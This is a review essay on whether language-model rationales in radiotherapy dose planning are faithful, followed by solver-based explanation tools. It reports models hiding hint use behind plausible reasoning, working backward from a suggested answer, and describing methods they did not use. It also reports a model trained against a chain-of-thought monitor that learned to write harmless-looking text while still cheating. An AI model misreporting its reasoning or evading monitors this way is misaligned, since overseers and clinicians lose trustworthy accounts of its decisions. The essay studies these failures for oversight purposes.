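Sorting logged rounds by spare volume is a crude test of what determines a planner's choices, but some researchers think a rationale shouldn't count as an explanation until it has passed some test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that a chain of thought often misleads readers about what drove the answer. They think developers who offer one as an explanation should check whether it is faithful and report the result. They don't want models to stop writing out their steps, because the text can help people communicate with a model and monitor it even when the text is a poor explanation.

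Their medical examples come from diagnosis, and most of their evidence comes from arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to a planner.

### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered to the output and correctly describes how they combined. It does not have to report everything the network computes. Their four conditions for faithfulness are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Suppose the planner in the invented iteration writes, "The 12 Gy volume is 2 cc below its limit, so I am raising the target's priority from 100 to 140."

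A rationale is causally relevant if each written step affects the model's choice. One way to test a step is to replace it with its opposite. Suppose the rationale says there is spare volume at 12 Gy, and a researcher changes this to say the 12 Gy volume is already at its limit. If the model still chooses 140, the original remark was irrelevant.

Causal dependence means that the conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on something the reasoning omits. Barez and colleagues imagine a model working out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, from a prompt that wrongly gives the total as 32 cm. The model may write out the geometry correctly, then copy 32 into the last line without mentioning where it came from. Similarly, the planner's prompt might contain an example plan with a priority of 140. The spare 2 cc could then have led the model to raise the priority,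 while the example determined by how much.

A rationale is complete if it includes every important cause. The planner's sentence leaves out the coverage of 93%, which presumably prompted the change. A physicist who relied on that sentence alone would expect the planner to raise the priority whenever there was room under the 12 Gy limit, even with coverage already at 97%.

A rationale is sound if its reasoning is correct by the standards of the field. The subtraction in the sentence is right, but 2 cc of room does not show that 140 is a safe choice, because finding out how far the volume will rise requires a new optimisation. A physicist can judge soundness without access to the model, but the other three conditions require evidence about how the model behaves.

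Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then describe all four of their conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary. Requiring all four would rule out an accurate report of a bad decision, such as the medical student's admission about delirium, so it seems better to judge soundness separately.

### Three kinds of failure

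The best-known failure is rationalising a biased answer. Barez and colleagues trace the evidence to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then often picked B for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

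Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test. They added a hint to the prompt and checked whether models that followed it mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though other researchers dispute how much a missing mention proves. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4.

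An equivalent case for a planner would be one where a physicist mentions that a colleague usually sets the priority to 140. If the model adopts 140 and cites the spare volume as the reason, the physicist may take this as independent support for her colleague's habit.

A model can also correct an error silently. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter without acknowledging the error. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have used something it did not write down. A planner might similarly misreport the 12 Gy volume as 11 cc but choose settings that suit the true 8 cc. A reader can catch this failure by comparing the text with the dose report.

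The third failure is an unstated shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, which matched the problem to "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It gave this account after answering, not in a chain of thought, but clinicians will ask a conversational planner for the same kind of account.

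Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought is incomplete rather than false when it omits a shortcut, and that it is still useful once somebody has validated it. They also say that only methods that examine the model's internals can detect the omission. This seems too pessimistic for planners, because logs from many patients can reveal a shortcut that a planner uses consistently.

### Early ablation tests

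Hints show what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the steps a model does write affect its answer. They cut chains of thought short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. Most experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

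The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. How much the written steps affected the answer had little to do with how much they improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the answers depended on them more than in any other set except algebra.

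Larger models tended to rely less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues also varied the difficulty of sums by changing their length and found that models relied less on their written steps when the sum was easier. They caution that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning, so a chain that passed their tests could still have been unfaithful in some way they had not thought of.

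### Results from newer models

These early figures come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer reasoning models do somewhat better on hint tests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The study inserted six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer into 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model in SAGE, had the second-lowest rate, at 56.3%.

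The scores depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge, Claude Sonnet 4, accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate to 82.6% and moved Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. QwQ-32B's score of 56.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often a SAGE rationale is faithful, but it is a reason to test the model before relying on its text.

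Young found that models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that claimed they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. They acknowledged it in only 35.5% of cases. This bears on dose planners, which see their own earlier settings in every round. Those settings are real and worth using, unlike the invented earlier answers in Young's hints, but a planner could still drift towards them without mentioning it.

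Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a device that hides the chain of thought and shows the clinician only a summary could omit the acknowledgement she needs.

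*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a chain of thought affect the answer by measuring the probability of the final answer after each step. Reasoning models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before they stopped writing, and the later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. So if a planner writes two pages, one line near the top may determine the plan, and the rest may only add detail.

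A suggestion in the prompt can leave a model's written reasoning with little or no effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that most chains of thought contained at least one step with an appreciable lasting effect when the prompt had no suggestion. When the prompt included one, such as an expert's opinion that the answer is B, most chains contained no such step. This matters for planners that clinicians steer by dialogue, because clinicians routinely make suggestions.

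### Why the text and the computation come apart

Barez and colleagues propose two main causes, both to do with how these networks work. A language model processes information in many components at once, but it has to write one word after another. Given 24 ÷ 3, it may recall the answer as a fact, recognise a line of the 8 times table and carry out the division, all at the same time. A written explanation usually describes only one of these routes. Much of the direct evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B. Barez and colleagues hypothesise that the mismatch will persist in larger models because the basic design is the same, which is a reasonable guess.

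Parallel processing does not by itself make a rationale unfaithful, because under their own definition the text may leave out anything causally unimportant. Suppose one route in a planner compares 93% coverage with the 95% goal, while another continues the upward trend of earlier priorities. If the text mentions only the coverage, the omission matters when the two routes can disagree, for instance when coverage has passed 95% but the trend still points upwards.

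The other cause is redundancy. A model may have several routes to the same answer and use another when one is blocked. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted. They credit the example to Lanham and colleagues, whose main text does not contain it, although the idea fits the results reported there.

An ablation test can therefore miss a reason that mattered, as it may have done with the facial features in the DiGeorge question. A change in the output is fairly good evidence that a reason mattered, but the lack of a change is weaker evidence that it didn't.

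Even changing the prompt to test a rationale can mislead, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. Deleting a line may also make the prompt so unnatural that this alone causes the model to behave oddly. SAGE picks its words partly at random, so a fair test would have to run the original and altered prompts many times each and include harmless edits for comparison.

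### How many papers rely on the text

To find out how common the problem is, Barez and colleagues surveyed the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, as of June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought or a similar phrase in the abstract. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read excerpts from each paper and graded its claims from L0 to L4, based mainly on which claims would be false if chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation.

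| Level | Role of the chain of thought | Invented example from radiotherapy | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No claim that it explains anything | Written steps improved target coverage | 63.1% (L0 and L1 together) |
| L1 | Passing mention | The abstract calls the planner interpretable, but nothing depends on it | |
| L2 | Presented to people as an explanation | The screen shows the rationale to the physicist | 15.2% |
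| L3 | The method depends on it | Researchers read rationales to find out why plans failed | 18.6% |
| L4 | A safety argument depends on it | A planner is fit for use because physicists can see its reasoning | 3.1% |

According to Barez and colleagues, the papers at the two highest levels, 21.7% of the total, rely on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37).

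Thirty-five papers are a small sample. If they were drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. The survey also covered medical AI papers in general and ended before Nusrat and colleagues published SAGE. Its main question is still useful for separating the claims about SAGE. If the text were unfaithful, the dose results would still stand, but there would be much less reason to consult the text after an adverse outcome, as has been proposed.

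Using GPT-4o as the classifier is a more serious weakness. A human annotator graded 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's grades and came within one level of them 80% of the time. In 10 of the papers, GPT-4o had assigned L3 or L4 and the annotator had not. If that sample resembled the whole survey, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those two levels, and the annotator would have rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. The 21.7% figure therefore probably overstates the share of papers that make explicit claims, unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that do. Barez and colleagues added automated and manual checks for the high-stakes fields, so the medical count may be more reliable than the overall one.

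### Replies to the argument

Barez and colleagues consider several objections to their own position, including that a good reason is useful whether or not it caused the output. If a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case but defends it with textbook medicine, a doctor can still check the defence. Herrewijnen and colleagues develop this idea and recommend treating rationales as arguments for people to evaluate. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their recommendation. Barez and colleagues reply that good arguments can hide a systematic error visible only in how the model decides.

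Another objection is that people also invent reasons for what they do, so faithfulness is too high a standard. Barez and colleagues agree that people do this, but reply that in critical fields others can check a person's reasons against documents. They add that training can lead a model to conceal its aims, and that researchers may inspect a network's activity in ways they may not inspect a colleague's mind. The point about documents is weaker in radiotherapy, because a planner's claims about dose can be checked just as a dosimetrist's can.

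Optimists expect better models to close the gap, and reasoning training does seem to help. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Making models larger does not obviously help. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning, and Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Training can also backfire. When researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for chains of thought that a monitor rated harmless, it learned to write harmless-looking text while still cheating on its tasks.

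The most important objection for planners is that a model may be unable to solve a hard task without its written steps. Most people can add 36 and 59 in their heads but need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers, and what they write is then part of the calculation. A model may likewise do its computation on a hard problem in the text it writes. Barez and colleagues take this objection seriously and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

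Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide good evidence for the objection. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
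| School mathematics problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Examination questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the mathematics problems contained corrupted numbers while the other sets contained misleading statements. But when Jia and Mu put misleading statements into the mathematics problems too, Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' internal activity. On easier questions, researchers could read a model's eventual answer from that activity long before the text revealed it, but on graduate-level science questions the answer emerged more gradually, along with the written reasoning.

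These results apply to SAGE only with qualifications. A small model that Jia and Mu tested after reasoning training followed corrupted steps less often overall, and difficulty affected it less. Their method also tests only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the text. Extra text can also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, but Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use such filler solved more problems with it. Removing a planner's two pages of text could therefore make its plan worse even if the plan did not depend on their content.

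### Is dose planning hard enough?

The planning system does much of the difficult work in dose planning, and the record of earlier attempts stores intermediate results, as written steps do in a long calculation. The language model may therefore be able to choose new settings without working through the problem in writing, at least when the figures clearly favor one change.

Llama's success with target coverage in SAGE suggests that written reasoning was not needed for that goal. If written reasoning helped at all in SAGE, it more likely helped with conformity, because the reasoning model gained more on that measure after the physicist's request.

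The test environment of Miao and colleagues poses a harder problem, in which the model must set 12 weights together over up to 16 rounds. Even the expert reference plans met only 73.7% of the individual clinical criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol's results with reduced feedback suggest that it had little need to reason about the latest dose to each organ, but it may still have needed to reason in writing about the average violation and the anatomy. The experiment can't show whether it needed to, because every model ran with its maker's default reasoning setting and none ran without written reasoning.

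The answer may also differ between models. In the same environment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the average violation by 0.486 Gy and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B reduced it by 0.405 Gy, both smaller reductions than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Jia and Mu define difficulty relative to the model, so a planning problem that Qwen can solve only by using its written steps might not require GPT-5.6 Sol to use them. A hospital that upgraded its planner to a stronger model would need to test the rationales again, since the new model might plan better while relying less on what it writes.

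Difficulty can also change within a single run. At the first attempt in the SAGE log, coverage was far too low and the plan was well under the 12 Gy limit, so the direction of the next change was obvious. Later in a difficult case, coverage may be just short of its goal while the brainstem dose and the 12 Gy volume are both close to their limits. The model's text might have no effect on early decisions but influence later ones, although it would read much the same throughout.

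Jia and Mu's method could test whether a real planner relies on its written rationale. A researcher would reverse the sentence about the spare 2 cc, leave the dose table unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model still raised the priority from 100 to 140, it would probably have relied on the table. That would be reassuring for the patient, because an error in the text would not affect the plan, but it would give the physicist less reason to treat the text as an explanation. If the model instead left the priority at 100, the sentence would matter to the decision, and so would any figure the model copied wrongly into it.

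## The view that explanations should come from the planning software, not the language model

A developer can avoid the question of whether a language model's rationale is faithful by having a formal planner or a validated clinical model compute the explanation instead. The language model only translates the user's question into a form that the software accepts and puts the result into ordinary language. If a physicist asks why a plan doesn't spare the cochlea, the answer comes from running the planning software again with a stricter dose limit for the cochlea, so the language model never has to report on its own workings.

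### Explainable planning

The idea is older than today's language models. In automated planning, a long-established branch of AI, a program takes a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goals, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goals. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argued that such software suits explanation well because people can read the description, change it and run the program again.

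Fox and colleagues saw little use in describing the algorithm's steps. Many planners choose whichever action most reduces an estimated distance to the goal, but users learn nothing new from "because it got me closer to the goal." Users who ask why the planner chose an action usually want to know why it chose that action over another they have in mind, which is a contrastive question. The researchers propose answering it by carrying out the plan up to the disputed step, inserting the user's action, planning again from there and comparing the results.

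Comparing the planner's plan with one that includes the user's action is difficult. The planner may undo the action and return to its original plan, and forbidding an immediate return may only delay it by a few steps. The comparison also needs a measure. If the planner minimised time and the user cares about cost, each plan may be better by a different measure, and the explanation has to make that clear.

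*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a wrapper that explains an existing planner's plans by turning each question into a hypothetical planning problem and giving it to the same planner to solve. A hospital could in principle add such a wrapper to its treatment planning system without changing the optimiser.

### A language model on each side of the planner

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a conversational version for everyday scheduling. The user picks goals from a list, and a planner either finds a plan that meets them or reports that none exists. The planner is built on Fast Downward, a widely used planning program. The user can ask questions, change the goals and try again. GPT-4.1-mini handles all the language tasks, each with its own prompt.

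A question suggester offers one to three questions as buttons, because lay users in a pilot study struggled to think of any. A question translator then sorts each question the user asks into one of six types. If no plan meets the chosen goals, the user can ask why, or how to fix it. If there is a plan but it misses a goal, the user can ask why the plan misses it, what would happen if they insisted on it, whether it is possible, and how to achieve it. The translator also matches the question to a goal on the list, so "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a question about whether the shopping goal is achievable. The interface shows the user this interpretation before answering.

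When a question mentions a goal that isn't on the list, a goal translator writes the goal as a logical formula. For example, "Never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula meaning that the kids are never in the store.

Conventional algorithms compute the explanation itself by finding goal conflicts and corrections. A goal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest of the set achievable. A correction is a minimal set of goals the user could drop to make all the others achievable. It must include at least one goal from each conflict, because otherwise that conflict would remain.

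Finally, an explanation translator receives the question, the conflicts and the corrections, and writes the reply. Its prompt tells the model to use only this information. When there are many conflicts, the model also decides which to mention and how to summarise them.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues justified this division of labour in an earlier workshop paper, *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), by arguing that language models cannot reliably carry out complex planning alone. That reason is becoming less convincing. One of the works the 2026 paper cites for it, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and Miao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol set radiotherapy weights better than their search methods did. A stronger reason is that a goal conflict is a fact about every possible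 plan. A second program can check that fact, and it would be just as useful to a clinician if the language model were an excellent planner.

### A worked example with four treatment goals

The following case is invented. A patient has a tumour next to the inner ear, and the physicist wants a radiosurgery plan with these goals:

- **Coverage:** at least 95% of the target receives the prescribed dose.
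- **Cochlea:** the average dose is at most 4 Gy.
- **Brainstem:** the highest dose is at most 12 Gy.
- **Time:** the beam is on for at most 40 minutes, because the patient finds it hard to lie still.

Suppose the planning software can determine, for any combination of these goals, whether a plan exists that meets them all. The table gives its results for the larger combinations.

| Goals enforced together | Achievable? |
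|---|---|
| Coverage, cochlea, brainstem | Yes |
| Coverage, brainstem, time | Yes |
| Cochlea, brainstem, time | Yes |
| Coverage, cochlea, time | No |
| All four | No |

The smaller combinations need no further runs, because a plan that meets three goals also meets any one or two of them. Every pair appears in at least one of the rows marked "yes", so all six pairs and all four single goals are achievable. This brings the total to 13 achievable combinations out of 15.

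The four goals are not achievable together, and one can find the conflict by hand by leaving out each goal in turn. Without the brainstem goal, the other three are still unachievable, so the brainstem goal is not part of the conflict and can be dropped. Leaving out any one of the remaining three makes the other two achievable, so the conflict is between coverage, cochlea and time. A plausible physical reason is that a dose that covers the target but falls off steeply before the cochlea needs many small, precisely placed portions of radiation, which take time to deliver.

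The current plan meets the coverage, brainstem and time goals, but gives the cochlea an average of 5 Gy. The physicist asks, "Why can the cochlear dose not be lower?" For a question about a set of unmet goals A, when the plan already meets the goals M, the rule that Fouilhé and colleagues use is:

{ C \ A : C is a conflict and C ⊆ M ∪ A }

The rule takes each conflict made up only of goals the plan already meets and goals the user is asking about, then removes the goals the user is asking about. If one resulting set contains another, the rule keeps only the smaller one. In this example, that leaves coverage and time. The answer is that no plan can bring the cochlea to 4 Gy while keeping both 95% coverage and the 40-minute limit, and that the physicist can reach 4 Gy by giving up either one.

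A language model without access to these results might wrongly write, "The cochlea lies very close to the target, so lowering its dose further would compromise coverage." This sounds plausible and resembles the remark about sparing the jawbone from Yang and colleagues' planner. But the first row of the table shows that coverage and the cochlea goal are compatible when the session can run longer. A physicist who believed the explanation would think she had to choose between treating the tumour fully and protecting the patient's hearing, when she could instead ask whether the patient would tolerate a longer session, perhaps with a sedative.

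Even the computed answer doesn't quite fit the physicist's question. She asked why the dose could not be *lower*, and the software explained why it could not be *4 Gy*. A plan at 4.5 Gy might meet every other goal. To find out, the software would have to tighten the cochlea's limit in steps until no plan met the other goals, then report the lowest dose at which one still did. A question translator that matches every question to an existing goal would not request this search, and the physicist might never learn that the plan could easily be improved.

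### The user study

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the value of conversation by comparing their system with a version that had no language model. That version offered a fixed menu of questions and answered each by filling in a standard sentence. Both versions used the same computed conflicts.

The 131 participants, recruited online, planned an afternoon for a parent and two children. After a practice task, they had 15 minutes to choose among 19 activities, each worth one to three points. Limited time and a car that only the parent could drive created 224 conflicts between activities. The best possible score was 27, which required dropping six activities, including one of the most valuable. Participants earned a bonus for getting close to that score.

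| Average per participant, unless stated | Fixed menu (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Number who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Minutes spent | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores are almost the same, and the difference is not statistically significant. But people with the language model found the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions, an average of 11.4, though one typed question could trigger several computations, and the average total was 41.7 computations. Typing is convenient because "Can I enforce any other goals?" takes one message instead of a dozen clicks.

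In the language model group, participants who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such correlation in the menu group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations build on one another. But keen participants may both ask more questions and score higher, and those in the menu group who asked many questions may just have been clicking through the goals one by one.

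The study tested lay participants on one moderately difficult puzzle, whereas a physicist would have years of training and ask harder questions. It had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found goal-conflict explanations better than none. Participants saw which goals each plan met but not the plan itself, so they depended on the explanations more than a physicist with a dose map would. The researchers also excluded anyone who never used the explanation interface, so the results describe people who were willing to ask questions.

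The lack of a difference in scores may be the most useful finding for a medical device. If physicists mostly ask the same few kinds of question, a menu with standard sentences may serve them about as well as a language model, and it cannot introduce errors by rewording an answer.

### Clinical risk scores

Medicine has working examples of this division of labour outside planning. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) connected GPT-4 to QRisk3, a score that British doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. When a doctor asks for a patient's risk, the language model sends the patient's data to QRisk3 and reports the score it returns. The model can also rerun the score with one value changed, and look things up in the clinical guidelines and the paper that introduced the score. A "source"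 display shows which tool the model used and with what input, so the doctor can check that the number came from QRisk3.

With these tools, GPT-4 answered 126 of 127 test questions correctly, compared with 56 without them. Thirty of the questions asked for a patient's risk, the reasons for it or the effect of changing a value, and GPT-4 alone got them all wrong because it had no way to run the score. It answered 96 of the other 97 correctly with the tools and 56 without, so the tools helped with facts as well as calculation. When asked which variables QRisk3 uses, GPT-4 alone left out at least one every time and usually invented others, such as asthma. The gap was smaller for a simple points-based stroke score, with 104 of 106 questions correct with the tools and 79 without, because the model had largely learned that score in training.

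These results are strong, but Imrie and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, did not test badly worded ones, and included no clinicians. The only failure was an answer that omitted the name of a database, and the system answered correctly when they reran the question. Presumably, a question it answered correctly could also get a wrong answer on another run.

A second version used a machine-learning risk model and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one moved it. For one patient, SHAP attributed a risk of 4.2% mainly to age and family history, while not smoking and being a woman lowered it. Because this explanation is calculated from the risk model, it is much better evidence about that model than a language model's guess would be. But it only explains a prediction. If the doctor asks what would happen with lower blood pressure, the model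 predicts the risk for a patient who already has lower blood pressure, which may differ from this patient's risk after treatment.

The explanation tool can itself mislead. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, used a language model only to narrate the output of models that predict poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They estimate how much input j contributed to a patient's prediction as

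φⱼ = f(x) − f(x with input j shuffled)

where f(x) is the predicted risk and shuffling replaces the patient's value with a random one from the data. Among the inputs are the pain scores at four and eight hours, and also their average and the difference between them. If the software shuffles the eight-hour score but leaves the average alone, the model still has much of the same information, and the score may look less important than it is. Redundancy can hide a cause here just as it can in an ablation test on a rationale. A language model could then narrate the figures perfectly and still leave the doctor with the wrong idea.

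### How translation can spoil a correct answer

Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 of the participants' questions and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goal correctly in 91. Most of the errors were in routing, where the model asked for unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up and so skipped the computation. Users usually just asked again.

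The more serious gap is that they did not measure whether the language model's final wording matched the conflicts the software computed. In the worked example, the software might correctly return "coverage and time", and the language model might shorten this to "sparing the cochlea would reduce coverage". The physicist would read much the same misleading sentence as before, but with more reason to believe it because it appeared to come from the planning software.

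Follow-up questions are a particular weakness, because the language model answers them from the list of conflicts without a new computation. *IPEXCO* (Eifler and Fouilhé, 2025), which describes the underlying platform, gives an example with three conflicts. The user asks whether one goal appears in all of them, and the model correctly names the delivery of a grandmother's groceries. It then confirms that dropping this goal would solve the problem. Anyone can check that by eye with three conflicts, but the main task in the user study had 224. When the language model answers such questions, it works out part of the explanation itself, and the user loses the guarantee that made the design attractive. Developers could fix this by sending "is dropping this goal enough?" back to the planner as a new problem and by showing the computed conflicts beside the model's text.

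The same applies when a user states a preference. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a language model interface for optimisation at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Users say in ordinary language which trade-offs they prefer, and the model converts this into settings for a solver. A trial on past courier assignments exposed errors in the conversion, which Ceyhan gives as a reason to show users the settings and let them correct them. If a physicist asks for "a bit less" dose to the cochlea and the model enters 4 Gy, she can object only if she can see the number.

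### Questions with no place in the model

A solver can answer only questions that its model of the problem can express. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), which turns users' questions into extra constraints for a planner, requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, down to the names of actions and objects. A treatment planning system has terms for organs, doses and beam settings, but not for whether the patient is already deaf in the other ear or whether surgery would be a better choice.

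The planning software's explanations also depend on its inputs being correct. Suppose a trainee has drawn the cochlea too large, so that it touches the target. The software may then correctly find that no plan can spare the cochlea, but its explanation will be valid only for the anatomy as drawn. A colleague who looked at the scan might spot the mistake, while someone who asked only about goal conflicts would get increasingly precise explanations of a conflict created by the drawing error.

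A language model can help here by telling the user when a question falls outside the planning model, and the goal translator's prompt includes this instruction. But the language model may instead force the question into the nearest available type. "Is it worth sparing this ear?" could easily become "Can the cochlea goal be satisfied?", which has a clear answer but doesn't help with her decision.

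### Proving that no better plan exists

The worked example also depends on the software reliably reporting when no plan exists. Fox and colleagues warn that planners are generally poor at proving that a problem has no solution. Other tools can sometimes do it by searching every possibility, but it is extremely difficult to turn such a search into a short argument that a person can follow. The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals. Computing them can take a long time, so for the user study the researchers fixed the goals and computed all the conflicts in advance. A physicist who adds a goal during a conversation would have to wait for the conflicts to be computed again.

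In dose planning, an optimiser can also miss a goal that another plan would meet, as happened in *OpenGray*. The software can prove that a goal is impossible if all the objectives and limits are linear, because a solver can then find the true optimum and certify it. A goal such as "95% of the target receives the full dose" does not fit this linear form, because it leaves open which 5% falls short, and each choice of that 5% gives a different optimisation problem.

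Mathematicians often handle such difficulties with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every real plan along with some impossible ones. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one, but finding a solution doesn't settle whether the real problem has one, because that solution may be one of the impossible plans. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* (2026) proposes letting the planner explore a relaxed version of the trade-offs. The software converts each chosen point into a feasible plan in real time, then automatically checks whether that plan is optimal. A trustworthy claim that no better plan exists requires roughly this process, which is very different from what the language model planners in the published studies do.

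### Exploring trade-offs directly

Radiotherapy has a way of answering many contrastive questions without text. In multicriteria optimisation, the software computes a set of plans with different weights on the goals. It aims for Pareto-optimal plans, in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The planner then moves through the set and sees how improving one goal worsens others. *Trading robustness* (2025) describes this as a replacement for the usual trial and error with weights. The software estimates the plans between the computed ones, so the accuracy of these estimates depends on how many plans it has computed.

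Speed used to be an obstacle in radiosurgery, where the patient often waits while staff prepare the plan. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for the Gamma Knife, a machine that focuses radiation from many cobalt sources on one point. The machine's planning software has one slider for the dose to healthy tissue and another for treatment time, but each adjustment needs a new optimisation. For each of 20 test cases, the method took between 3 and 110 seconds to compute 441 plans, one for every combination of the two sliders in steps of 0.05. A physicist who wonders why the treatment can't be shorter could then move the time slider and watch coverage and dose change.

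A slider is better than a sentence for a question like that because it shows how much of one goal must be given up to improve another. Identifying a goal conflict shows only that certain thresholds are incompatible. In the worked example, the slider might show that eight extra minutes would lower the cochlea dose to 4 Gy, and that most of the benefit comes in the first three.

The method's plans are optimal only for fixed positions of the radiation's focus and for a sample of points in the tissue. More importantly for the physicist's question, the method sets hard limits on the dose to organs at risk and has no slider for them. To see the effect of sparing the cochlea, she would have to change its limit and recompute the whole set of plans, though this would take only a minute or two. The interface is easy to use with two sliders but would not be with ten.

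A conversational layer could help here by turning a request such as "keep the coverage but see what you can do for the cochlea" into a position among the computed plans. The early evidence is mixed. In simulations on standard optimisation puzzles, Ceyhan found that *ParetoChat* needed to compute fewer solutions than established interactive methods, but its solutions were less consistent in quality. Another language model simulated the user, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work for people.

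### The language model's own choices

Solver-based explanations cover the plan but not the language model's own choices. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* acknowledges a similar limit. Its method works with any planner, so it cannot directly address questions about the planning process. This matters less with a traditional planner because its programmers know how it selects each action, whereas nobody has that knowledge of a language model.

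If a hospital added a solver-based explainer to SAGE, the physicist could learn that no plan meets both the coverage and cochlea goals within 40 minutes, but not why the model had chosen its settings. A hospital can avoid this problem by not using the language model to plan, as Fouilhé and colleagues did, but it then loses whatever skill the model has at finding good settings.

Even as a translator, the language model affects what people find out through the questions it suggests. Participants in the user study took 61.7% of their questions from its suggestions. They most often asked whether they could add another goal, a type of question the model also suggested frequently. They asked less often why goals conflicted or what they might give up. The solver could explain every conflict, but it had no record of why the model suggested some questions rather than others.

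## The view that safety should rest on checking the plan

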